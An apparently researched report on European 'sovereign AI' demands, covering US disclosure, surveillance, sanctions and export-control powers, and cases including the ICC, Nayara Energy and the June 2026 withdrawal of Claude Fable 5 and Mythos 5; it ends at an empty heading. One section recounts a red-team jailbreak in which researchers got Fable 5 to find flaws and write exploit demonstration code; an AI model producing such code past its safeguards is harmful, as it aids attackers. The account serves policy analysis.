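# European demands for sovereign AI and foreign developers' control over deployed models

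## What do European buyers mean by sovereign AI, and what controls does a model's developer hold?

European governments and companies increasingly ask for "sovereign AI", by which they usually mean AI services arranged so that foreign governments and companies can neither interrupt the service nor read the data. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package of laws and plans to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said at a press conference that one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, as Chavez reports in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026). She also named the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law on access to data that companies hold abroad, as a reason why American cloud and AI providers would struggle to meet the strictest of the proposed rules.

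Both fears concern extraterritorial control, a state's power to make companies under its jurisdiction act on data or services in other countries. They are otherwise quite different, and Chavez objects that Virkkunen treats them as one. In an interruption, the US government forbids an American company from serving a customer. The company then closes the account or stops sending software fixes, and the customer's system fails at once or deteriorates over months. With data access, the government orders the supplier to hand over files, but the service keeps running and the customer may never find out.

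The objection matters in practice because protection against one of these powers may not help against the other. A customer that encrypts its stored files and keeps the only key is largely protected from an order to produce them, since the supplier can hand over only scrambled text, but the supplier can still close the account. A standby system with a European company would keep the customer running during an interruption, but it would not protect files that an American company already holds in readable form. Encryption also protects less in AI than in storage, because a model can answer a question only if the system running it processes the question in readable form. Engineers are working on hardware that shields data during processing, which Chavez considers promising but not yet a complete answer.

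### How the demand grew

The fear about data is the older one. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency intercepted Europeans' communications. *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) traces the lawsuits that followed. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the agreement's successor. A third agreement, from 2023, survived a first challenge in September 2025, and an appeal was still pending in July 2026.

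France had by then tried to build its own alternative. According to Cloud Temple, a French cloud company with its own interest in the story, a state-backed project called Andromède produced two cloud companies in 2012, Cloudwatt and Numergy, and the state put €75 million into each. It says the two had promised joint sales of nearly €1 billion for 2017, but Cloudwatt reported only €2 million for 2014. Rudolph (2025), in *A 'Kill Switch' Could Shutter Europe's Access to US Tech. Here's How*, dates the term "sovereign cloud" to at least 2016, when it described French efforts to shield data from American law enforcement. The CLOUD Act came two years later, so it added to an existing worry. Since 2021 the French government has pursued a strategy of "trusted" cloud services for the state's most sensitive data. Ministers told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the strategy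 rests partly on SecNumCloud, a qualification that the national cybersecurity agency awards to cloud services.

In July 2022 seven mostly northern EU countries (Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) signed a joint paper opposing a proposed "sovereignty requirement" in the EU's security certificate for cloud services. According to *Technical is political* (2025), a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies, they argued that the requirement would exclude too many companies, notably American ones, and bring political criteria into a technical scheme.

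By 2026 most of the northern sceptics had joined France in looking for ways to strengthen European suppliers, Propp writes in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Some of the reasons were economic. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's failure to develop an innovative technology sector, and it started a wide debate about competitiveness. The other reasons were American actions. In early 2025 Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and Rudolph recounts that Europeans began to ask whether it could withdraw commercial cloud services in the same way. The United States also imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Demands that the United States acquire or control Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark, followed in early 2026. In workshops on the transatlantic relationship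 held for DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), one participant described a "material shift" in how European capitals saw the United States after the Greenland dispute. That is one person's description, but it fits the change in Danish opinion.

Companies say they are moving in the same direction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports on a 2025 survey by the consultancy Accenture of 1,928 organisations in 28 countries. Of the European respondents, 62% were seeking sovereign solutions because of geopolitical uncertainty. The figure was 80% in Denmark and 72% in Ireland, two of the countries that had signed the 2022 paper. A separate survey of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe, by the research firm Gartner, found that 61% would shift towards local cloud providers for geopolitical reasons. These surveys measure intentions, and market figures do not yet show a shift of that size.

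Those figures come from the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, the regulation at the centre of the June package. EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies, which Propp names as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google, hold more than 70% of the market. The market grew throughout, so European providers may not have sold less even though their share fell. Other estimates differ somewhat. EUISS puts the European share at 27% in 2017 and the main US providers' share at 65% in 2024. In 2025 Clara Chappaz, then French digital minister, put the combined share of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google at up to 80%.

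All of these figures measure cloud computing in general, including storage, databases and rented processing power, rather than the market for AI models. They matter for AI because an organisation without the specialised machines that a large model needs has to rent them, and judging by these figures, it will most likely rent from an American company.

### What buyers ask for

Buyers broadly agree that they don't want to be cut off or spied on, but they agree less on what else sovereign AI means. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) observes that governments and companies use the word "sovereignty" differently. Governments tend to mean national autonomy, but some want every component of their AI to be domestic and others would settle for some leverage over foreign suppliers. Companies more often mean operational control, such as running a model on their own premises,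 avoiding dependence on a vendor, and keeping hold of their data. In *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe's Technology Strategy*, Kirschniak, Rulf and colleagues report that the European companies they surveyed in spring 2026 broadly agreed that sovereignty matters but differed sharply over what it should achieve.

The European Commission's official definition is broader than any of these. *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. This covers chip factories and technical standards as well as how any particular service is run.

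Tenders are a better guide to what buyers mean than definitions are, because bidders have to answer them. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets out the criteria it used when buying cloud services for the EU's own institutions. One criterion is a bidder's ability to keep operating securely against "requests to cease or suspend the service". Another is whether the customer alone controls the keys to its encrypted data. These correspond closely to the two fears, that foreigners could stop a service or read the data in it. A further criterion is the extent to which companies develop, train, host and govern the AI models under EU control. A model trained by a Californian company might run for years on isolated servers in Lyon, where nobody in the United States could read its inputs or stop it, and still score badly on origin. European buyers therefore sometimes use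 "sovereignty" to mean both security and industrial policy, and a product can satisfy one without the other.

Sellers define sovereign AI to suit their products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) compares what the largest American companies sell under this label. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, promises countries ownership of AI systems built on its chips. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers to store data locally and adapt its models to local languages, but it sells access to the models and does not let customers own them.

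### Models, copies and controls

The difference between owning a model and having access to it is whether the customer holds the file of its *weights*, the very large set of learned numbers that training produces. Anyone with that file, suitable computers and the software to load it can run the model. Most customers never receive the file and instead have *hosted access*, which means they send a question over a network to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receive an answer.

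A *deployed copy* is a particular set of weights running on particular machines for a particular customer. If a bank in Milan and a ministry in Paris each run the same model on their own machines, there are two deployed copies, and correcting one does not change the other. A developer that "withdraws a model" is acting on some set of these copies, and its power to stop or correct them may differ from one copy to the next.

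A developer may hold six controls over a copy of its model. If a cloud company runs the machines, that company may hold some of these controls instead.

Control of *access* is the power to decide who may use the copy. It lets a developer cut off one customer or all of them. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended two of its models for all customers after a US government order. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on openly built AI search systems, cites this suspension as a reason to want more control.

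*Possession of the weights* determines whether a customer can still run a model after its account closes, which is impossible if the developer has the only copy. A customer with the weights on its own disks can restart the model and make further copies that the developer may not know about. Possession may still not give a customer everything it wants because, as *Project Greenhouse* points out, the holder of someone else's weights continues to depend on decisions made earlier in the model's development.

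*Updates* replace the weights with a newer version or repair the software around them. Suppose someone discovers a prompt that makes a model explain how to break into a hospital's network. The developer can train a corrected version, but each deployed copy stays vulnerable until someone installs it. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* describes a service that keeps running after a break with its technology supplier but no longer receives updates or security patches. A buyer could still use such a service, but newly discovered flaws would remain unfixed.

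A *licence* is the legal permission to use the model, and the developer can limit how long it lasts and what uses it covers. When a bank's three-year licence runs out, its copy of the model may still work, but the bank no longer has the right to use it. Some software checks for a valid licence and will not start without one. Without such a check, the developer must rely on the customer's honesty or go to court.

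*Monitoring* lets the developer learn what a copy is doing. The developer may read logs of users' requests or receive telemetry, which is data a system sends back to its supplier about its use and condition. A developer that notices one account requesting password-stealing code a thousand times a day can investigate and act. The same logs may contain a company's confidential documents, which connects the two European fears, because data that a US company can access is also, as Chavez notes, within reach of US legal process.

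*Technical support* is help from people who understand the system. Suppose a city council replaces some of its processors, the model begins to crash, and only the developer's engineers know why. If they stop responding, the council may lose the service even though no one has switched it off.

A worried buyer sees each of these controls as a way for somebody abroad to interfere. A developer also needs them to stop or repair a copy of the model that has turned out to be dangerous, and to notice when someone is misusing it. The same command closes an account whether the developer is following Washington's orders or stopping an attack on a power grid. A buyer who blocks foreign interference may well block these safety measures too, and how often that happens depends on where the copy runs and who runs it.

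European customers can obtain a model in five main ways:

- The developer's own service: the customer sends requests over a network to machines that the developer runs or rents, as users of ChatGPT do.
- A US cloud's European region: an American cloud company runs the service from data centres in Europe, as Amazon does with its AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which EU residents operate.
- US software run by a European operator: a European company runs the cloud on American technology, as S3NS, in which the French group Thales holds the majority, does with Google's.
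- A disconnected installation: the system runs on the customer's premises or in a secure facility with no network link to its supplier, an arrangement also called air-gapped, which Google offers through Google Distributed Cloud.
- Weights delivered to the customer: the customer receives the file and runs the model on machines it controls, as it can with Nemotron, a family of models whose weights Nvidia publishes.

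These can overlap, since a defence ministry might, for instance, run delivered weights on machines with no outside link.

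## What can United States law make an American AI provider do in Europe?

American law can make a provider hand over data it holds in Europe, assist secretly with surveillance, or stop serving a European customer. These powers come from different statutes, though public debate often attributes them all to the CLOUD Act. That act only compels disclosure. Sanctions and export control laws can force a provider to switch off a model, but they do not give anyone access to a customer's files.

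### Orders to disclose data

The CLOUD Act's central provision, section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), an article co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, explains that this obligation depends on control of the data rather than its location. Storing data in Frankfurt therefore does not by itself protect it if the American company can retrieve it.

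The provision binds companies that carry electronic communications, such as email providers, and companies that store or process data for customers remotely. These categories date from 1986 and do not mention AI, but a hosted model does process what its customers send it, and investigators already go to AI companies for evidence. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests from law enforcement and government agencies for the content of users' data and disclosed data in 62 cases.

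United States law can also bind a provider that is not American. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, "minimum contacts" with the United States are enough. The law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* says those bound include European subsidiaries of American companies and European companies that sell to customers in the United States. It also mentions a paper from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which suggests that a European company might be bound merely because it employs Americans who can access the data.

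The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out the procedures prosecutors use, which predate the CLOUD Act. They need a warrant to obtain recent emails, or to take content from a remote storage or processing service without telling the customer. A judge issues a warrant only if there is probable cause to believe that the material is evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can obtain some other content with a subpoena, or with a court order that has a lower standard of proof, but they must notify the customer first unless the law allows a delay. Microsoft says it requires a warrant or its local equivalent before it releases any content.

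A warrant must also specify what it covers, so it cannot authorise bulk collection. Microsoft France relied on these limits when it told a French National Assembly inquiry that the CLOUD Act allows no mass access (*Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). That is correct, but it leaves out intelligence surveillance, which works under other rules.

Prosecutors preparing an order can require the provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90. The statute also bars lawsuits against a provider for complying, so a European customer that learns of a disclosure afterwards is unlikely to get a remedy from the provider in an American court.

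### The conflict with European law

A provider that obeys an American order may break European law. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers demands for personal data from foreign courts and authorities. The French senator Olivia Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, explains that such a demand has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, American prosecutors ask a European government for the evidence, whereas under the CLOUD Act they go straight to the company. For non-personal data, a 2023 EU law requires cloud providers to take technical, organisational and legal measures against access by foreign governments.

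The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court, within 14 days, to cancel or change an order that conflicts with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a "United States person" nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs, among other things, the American interest in the investigation, the foreign government's interest in preventing disclosure, the penalties the provider might face, and whether investigators could get the information in a less harmful way. Until the judge decides, the provider normally has to preserve the data but does not have to hand it over.

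This procedure does not help EU customers because the EU, unlike Britain and Australia, has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. A government qualifies only if it has such an agreement in force and gives providers similar rights under its own law.

A provider with a French or German customer has to rely on comity, an older principle under which American judges may give way to foreign law. Congress expressly preserved it. The law firm CMS thinks a comity argument could succeed where a provider has acted in good faith and still faces severe penalties abroad, but it knows of no cloud provider that has tried one in court. CMS attributes this to American restraint, noting that prosecutors who want data held abroad must first get approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. This requirement is weaker protection than a right to object, since the department can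 change it.

An agreement between the EU and the United States could open the statutory route. Participants in a May 2026 DFRLab workshop said that negotiators had made substantial progress before 2025 but that the talks were now frozen. An American company can also receive a European order that American law forbids it to obey. Since 18 August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed European investigators to order providers, including foreign ones, to hand over data directly, while American law restricts what American companies may give to foreign police.

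CMS cites such European powers as evidence that the CLOUD Act is not unusual. The comparison is fair for the legal texts, but Europe is more exposed in practice, because American companies hold most of the European cloud market and European companies have no comparable share of the American one.

### What Microsoft has admitted and disclosed

French senators raised the problem directly with Microsoft on 10 June 2025, during an inquiry into public procurement. The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists as witnesses Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the senators asked about data that public bodies had entrusted to Microsoft through UGAP, a central purchasing agency.

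The senators asked Carniaux, who was under oath, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without French agreement. He replied, "No, I can't guarantee that," according to the inquiry's report, which Brussels Signal's *Digital vassals* (2025) quotes. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that he also said Microsoft contests abusive requests but must hand over data when it receives a valid order. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he said no European company had yet been affected.

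Carniaux described a legal obligation and did not say that any French data had gone to the US government. The senators considered the obligation itself serious. The French Senate's summary, *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, called it a "clear error" to have placed a national platform of health data for research on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft's figures for the following six months include a disclosure of the kind the senators feared. Between July and December 2025, Microsoft received 190 requests worldwide for the data of enterprise customers, including governments and universities. It had to provide information in 94 cases, including content in 45 of them. American authorities received content belonging to three non-American customers whose data was stored outside the United States. One of the three was in the EU or EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).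 CMS notes that there were five such customers in the same period of 2024, none of them in the EU or EFTA. Amazon reports that it has disclosed no content of this kind from its cloud since it began counting in 2020.

These numbers are very small for companies with so many customers. None of Microsoft's enterprise disclosures involved content from Azure, where organisations run their own applications, including AI models. Individuals are more exposed than organisations. In the same six months, Microsoft received 115 American warrants for consumers' content stored outside the United States. The enterprise figures cover only demands from law enforcement. Microsoft counts demands from intelligence agencies separately, and the law limits what it may publish about them.

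### Intelligence surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, is the main power behind those demands. It allows the government to direct an American communications or technology company to help it collect the communications of specific foreigners outside the United States. The collection must be for foreign intelligence, for example on terrorism, weapons proliferation or cyberattacks. A special court approves the programme once a year and reviews failures to comply with its rules, but no judge issues a warrant for each target, and the government does not have to suspect the target of a crime.

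A company can challenge a directive in court, and Microsoft says it has successfully challenged national security demands. The company is never allowed to tell the customer about the directive, and it may publish only broad ranges, after a six-month delay. For January to June 2025, Microsoft reported fewer than 500 FISA orders for content, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. That total covers several FISA powers and all countries, and it counts a person with several accounts more than once. Nobody outside the US government and Microsoft can tell how many of the accounts belonged to Europeans or to European ministries.

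Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 while Congress was arguing over its renewal. Chavez explained in July that collection would continue into 2027 under the certifications already in force. The lapse therefore gave European customers no immediate relief.

Europeans' protection against misuse rests mostly on a presidential order. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found American surveillance disproportionate and the remedies for Europeans inadequate. The United States responded with Executive Order 14086, which limits data collection and creates a court to review complaints. Chavez points out that the next president could repeal it.

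Another order, Executive Order 12333, governs intelligence that American agencies gather abroad by their own means, such as tapping cables. Microsoft states that the order contains no power to compel a company, and Chavez describes it as collection without a provider's help. Richard's summary for the French Senate is therefore wrong to list it among the laws that can force a provider to hand over data. Avoiding American providers does not protect against this kind of spying, which does not depend on them.

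### Orders to stop a service

Sanctions are the more targeted way to interrupt a service. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency can block dealings with foreign people and organisations. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat", arising wholly or largely abroad, to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. Once the Treasury Department designates a target, an American company breaks the law if it continues to serve them. For example, the sanctions against the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court put the court's Microsoft email at risk.

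A provider can do little to resist. Rudolph, a former White House cybersecurity official, cites the Congressional Research Service's finding that most lawsuits against uses of this act have failed, and that the few successes did not seriously weaken it. In May 2025 a trade court rejected the act as a basis for President Trump's tariffs, but tariffs were a novel use of the law, which is ordinarily used to forbid business with named foreigners. Using it in Europe against the customers of cloud companies as a group would also be novel. Rudolph thinks this is legally possible, because the act covers threats to the American economy and Trump has said that European regulation harms that economy.

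Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can forbid the supply of American technology, or require a licence for it, based on its destination, use or user. For example, suppliers need a licence to provide controlled technology to foreign organisations on the department's Entity List. Foreign direct product rules extend the controls to certain goods made outside the United States with American technology. These can include chips made in Asia with American tools, so a European cloud company might lose its supply of processors even if it has never dealt with an American seller.

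The Commerce Department can also restrict access by nationality, which is hard for an online service to enforce because it often has little information about its users' citizenship. When the department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models, the company disabled both models for everyone.

Providers can apply for licences, and the government sometimes grants them generously. After it restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei, it licensed suppliers to keep existing Huawei networks running. Chavez stresses that these licences are discretionary. Under existing rules, the department can revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Chavez proposes normally giving allies a warning and a chance to fix the problem first.

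A president might not need a formal order. Rudolph suggests that the White House could threaten a provider's federal contracts unless it stopped serving certain Europeans. The company could sue, but it might prefer to comply.

In August 2025 Rudolph nevertheless considered a unilateral cutoff of Europe a remote possibility, because trade and investment between the two sides came to €1.6 trillion in 2023. Participants in another DFRLab workshop, in June 2026, disagreed about the danger. Some noted that global finance had survived when individual countries lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. That may reassure someone worried about the network as a whole, but it would be little comfort to a ministry in a country that lost access.

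### Why encryption helps against only one kind of order

A customer who holds the only encryption key can defeat a disclosure order, because the CLOUD Act does not empower the government to make a provider decrypt data or require providers to remain able to decrypt it. Richard reports that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption an inadequate safeguard, partly because customers mostly keep their keys in the cloud as well. An order may then reach the key along with the files. Even if the customer keeps the key secure, *metadata*, such as who connected to a service and when, generally remains exposed.

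A model has to process questions in readable form, so how long the provider keeps the questions and answers is as important as who holds the encryption key. A prosecutor can demand existing logs, but the duty to preserve covers only records the provider already has. Section 702 may go further, because it compels providers to help with continuing surveillance as well as hand over stored files.

Holding its own encryption key does not protect a customer from losing service under sanctions or export controls, because the provider can close an account without reading anything in it. If the encrypted files are in the provider's own data centre, the customer may no longer be able to download them.

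### A ministry in Frankfurt

Suppose a German ministry uses an American company's model, which the company runs in its own data centre in Frankfurt. Officials upload draft policy papers and ask questions about them. The ministry encrypts its stored papers with a key it keeps in Berlin, but the company keeps readable logs of the questions and answers for 30 days.

An American prosecutor investigating a bribe could obtain a warrant for one official's account. The provider would have to hand over the relevant logs and account records from Frankfurt, along with the stored documents, though only in encrypted form. Before complying, it could ask the prosecutor to seek the data from the ministry instead, or argue in court for comity, meaning respect for another country's laws and interests. The ministry might learn of the warrant late or not at all.

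An intelligence agency interested in the same official's work on arms exports could use Section 702 without alleging any crime. The provider would then have to assist in secret, and the agency might also obtain questions the official had not yet asked. The agency might instead try to intercept the traffic between Berlin and Frankfurt itself, but it would then have to defeat any encryption on the connection.

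Neither method would interrupt the service, but sanctions or export restrictions could, even with the machines in Frankfurt working and the key safe in Berlin. If the Treasury sanctioned the minister personally, the provider would have to stop serving the minister and might suspend the whole ministry out of caution. If the Commerce Department put the ministry on the Entity List, the provider would need a licence to continue. A ban on foreign access to the model would cut off the ministry along with every other German user, although the US government had no complaint against the ministry.

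All of these orders except the interception depend on something the provider can do, such as reading a log, closing an account or sending an update. If the ministry ran the model on its own isolated machines, the provider would have no logs to disclose and no account to close. An American order could still stop the provider from sending updates or technical help.

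## When have services to foreign users been cut off, and what did each case show?

In 2025, the International Criminal Court in The Hague and an Indian oil refiner had problems with Microsoft services because of sanctions. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time, and Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all customers worldwide.

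### The International Criminal Court

On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. It also reported that British banks had blocked his accounts.

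Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists that the company's actions had in no way involved ending services to the ICC, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft also told the Danish press that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it had never suspended its services to the court. Both denials are about services to the court as a whole, and neither contradicts the report that Khan lost the account. When a member of parliament asked what the case implied for the British government's use of Microsoft products, ministers declined to comment because Microsoft had "strongly denied" blocking the account, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

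Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward testified at the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) hearing on 10 February 2026. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* quotes him as saying that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email. Microsoft later said this testimony was inaccurate and corrected it. Chavez writes that the correction followed reports that the company had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose its service entirely. If those reports are right, the court had little choice, though its own staff may have closed the account.

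By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven ICC officials: Khan, both deputy prosecutors and eight judges. American companies that provide them with technology services risk fines of up to $1 million or twenty years in prison. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from the news site Justice Info, reports that a sanctioned judge uses the same systems as everyone else at the court, and that lawyers could not say exactly which services the ban covered. Benjamin Thorne, who studies the prosecutor's use of technology at the University of Reading, warns that companies may therefore withdraw more services than the law requires. The prosecutor's office slowed down in the first months, but investigations continued, and the court made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving it.

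In September 2025 the Trump administration reportedly considered sanctioning the whole court, which would be far more serious. The prosecutor's office stores and analyses its evidence on cloud systems from companies in Chicago and Boston, and Thorne expects that such sanctions would halt the court's work. On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German state. Months later it was still working with Microsoft, and nobody outside the court knew how far the move had gone.

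### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner backed by the Russian oil company Rosneft, as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara on 28 July. PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara complained it could no longer reach its own data and tools, although it had fully paid for its licences.

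Nayara sued the same day. Microsoft restored email, its Teams messaging service and the other services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, after an interruption of about two days. Rediff (2025) reports that the court then recorded the immediate complaint as resolved and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. Because Microsoft acted before the hearing, it is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced its decision. Microsoft said only that it was committed to its customers and was in talks with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

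News reports agree that Microsoft suspended Nayara's services because of EU sanctions. It is less clear whether the sanctions required this, and Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of them. The quick reversal suggests that Microsoft had some choice. The case also shows that decisions made outside Washington can lead an American company to cut off a foreign customer, since a refinery in Gujarat lost its email because of EU sanctions. A large supplier has to consider the law wherever it does business.

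### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to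 comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, continued to work.

Some customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud. At 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's outage record, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), preserves the notice. Customers in Amazon's Frankfurt region therefore lost access to the models along with those in Virginia.

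In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the interruption could also affect companies that had built Claude into sales systems or programming tools. Some of these tools switch automatically to the newest model, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without deciding to. The interruption probably did less damage than it would have a year later, because the models were three days old and customers could return to Opus 4.8.

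### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The letter gave no technical details. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave more of the government's account (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and it refused. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable.

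The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any errors. It also argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, a Chinese or Russian intelligence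 service could still get everything in the report elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the company showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that raised the alarm was misleading.

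The government maintained that it had done its own analysis. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and he pointed to the department's centre for testing AI. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

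Critics of Anthropic pointed to its own warning in April that an earlier Mythos model was too risky to distribute widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Others suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow certain military uses. The public evidence is not enough to determine the motive. Anthropic has published test results on the danger that others can try to repeat, whereas the letter contained no findings to check.

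### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls govern what leaves the country or passes to foreigners, so the legality of the order depends on what a person in Paris receives when Fable 5 answers a question. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because military intelligence services in certain countries might obtain them. The department had previously used these "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

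Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three things the department might claim to control. The law fits the model's weights best, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. Controlling the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers but let European customers keep their access. Second, the department could treat dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, as controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. Third, it could claim that any use of the model by a foreigner is an export.

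The department's past statements count against that broadest claim. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might respond. It could argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign developers can question a model on a huge scale and train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States cover only source code, the version programmers write. They exclude the version computers run, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source. According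 to the essay, there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly.

The order's scope is also hard to defend. The provision on military intelligence covers a list of countries including China and Russia, yet Lutnick's order applied equally to Canadians and the French. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the order's legal and factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to annul the order.

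The department lifted the controls a week later. The department's weak legal position gives European customers little reassurance, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court would have taken much longer to rule.

### The reversal and its terms

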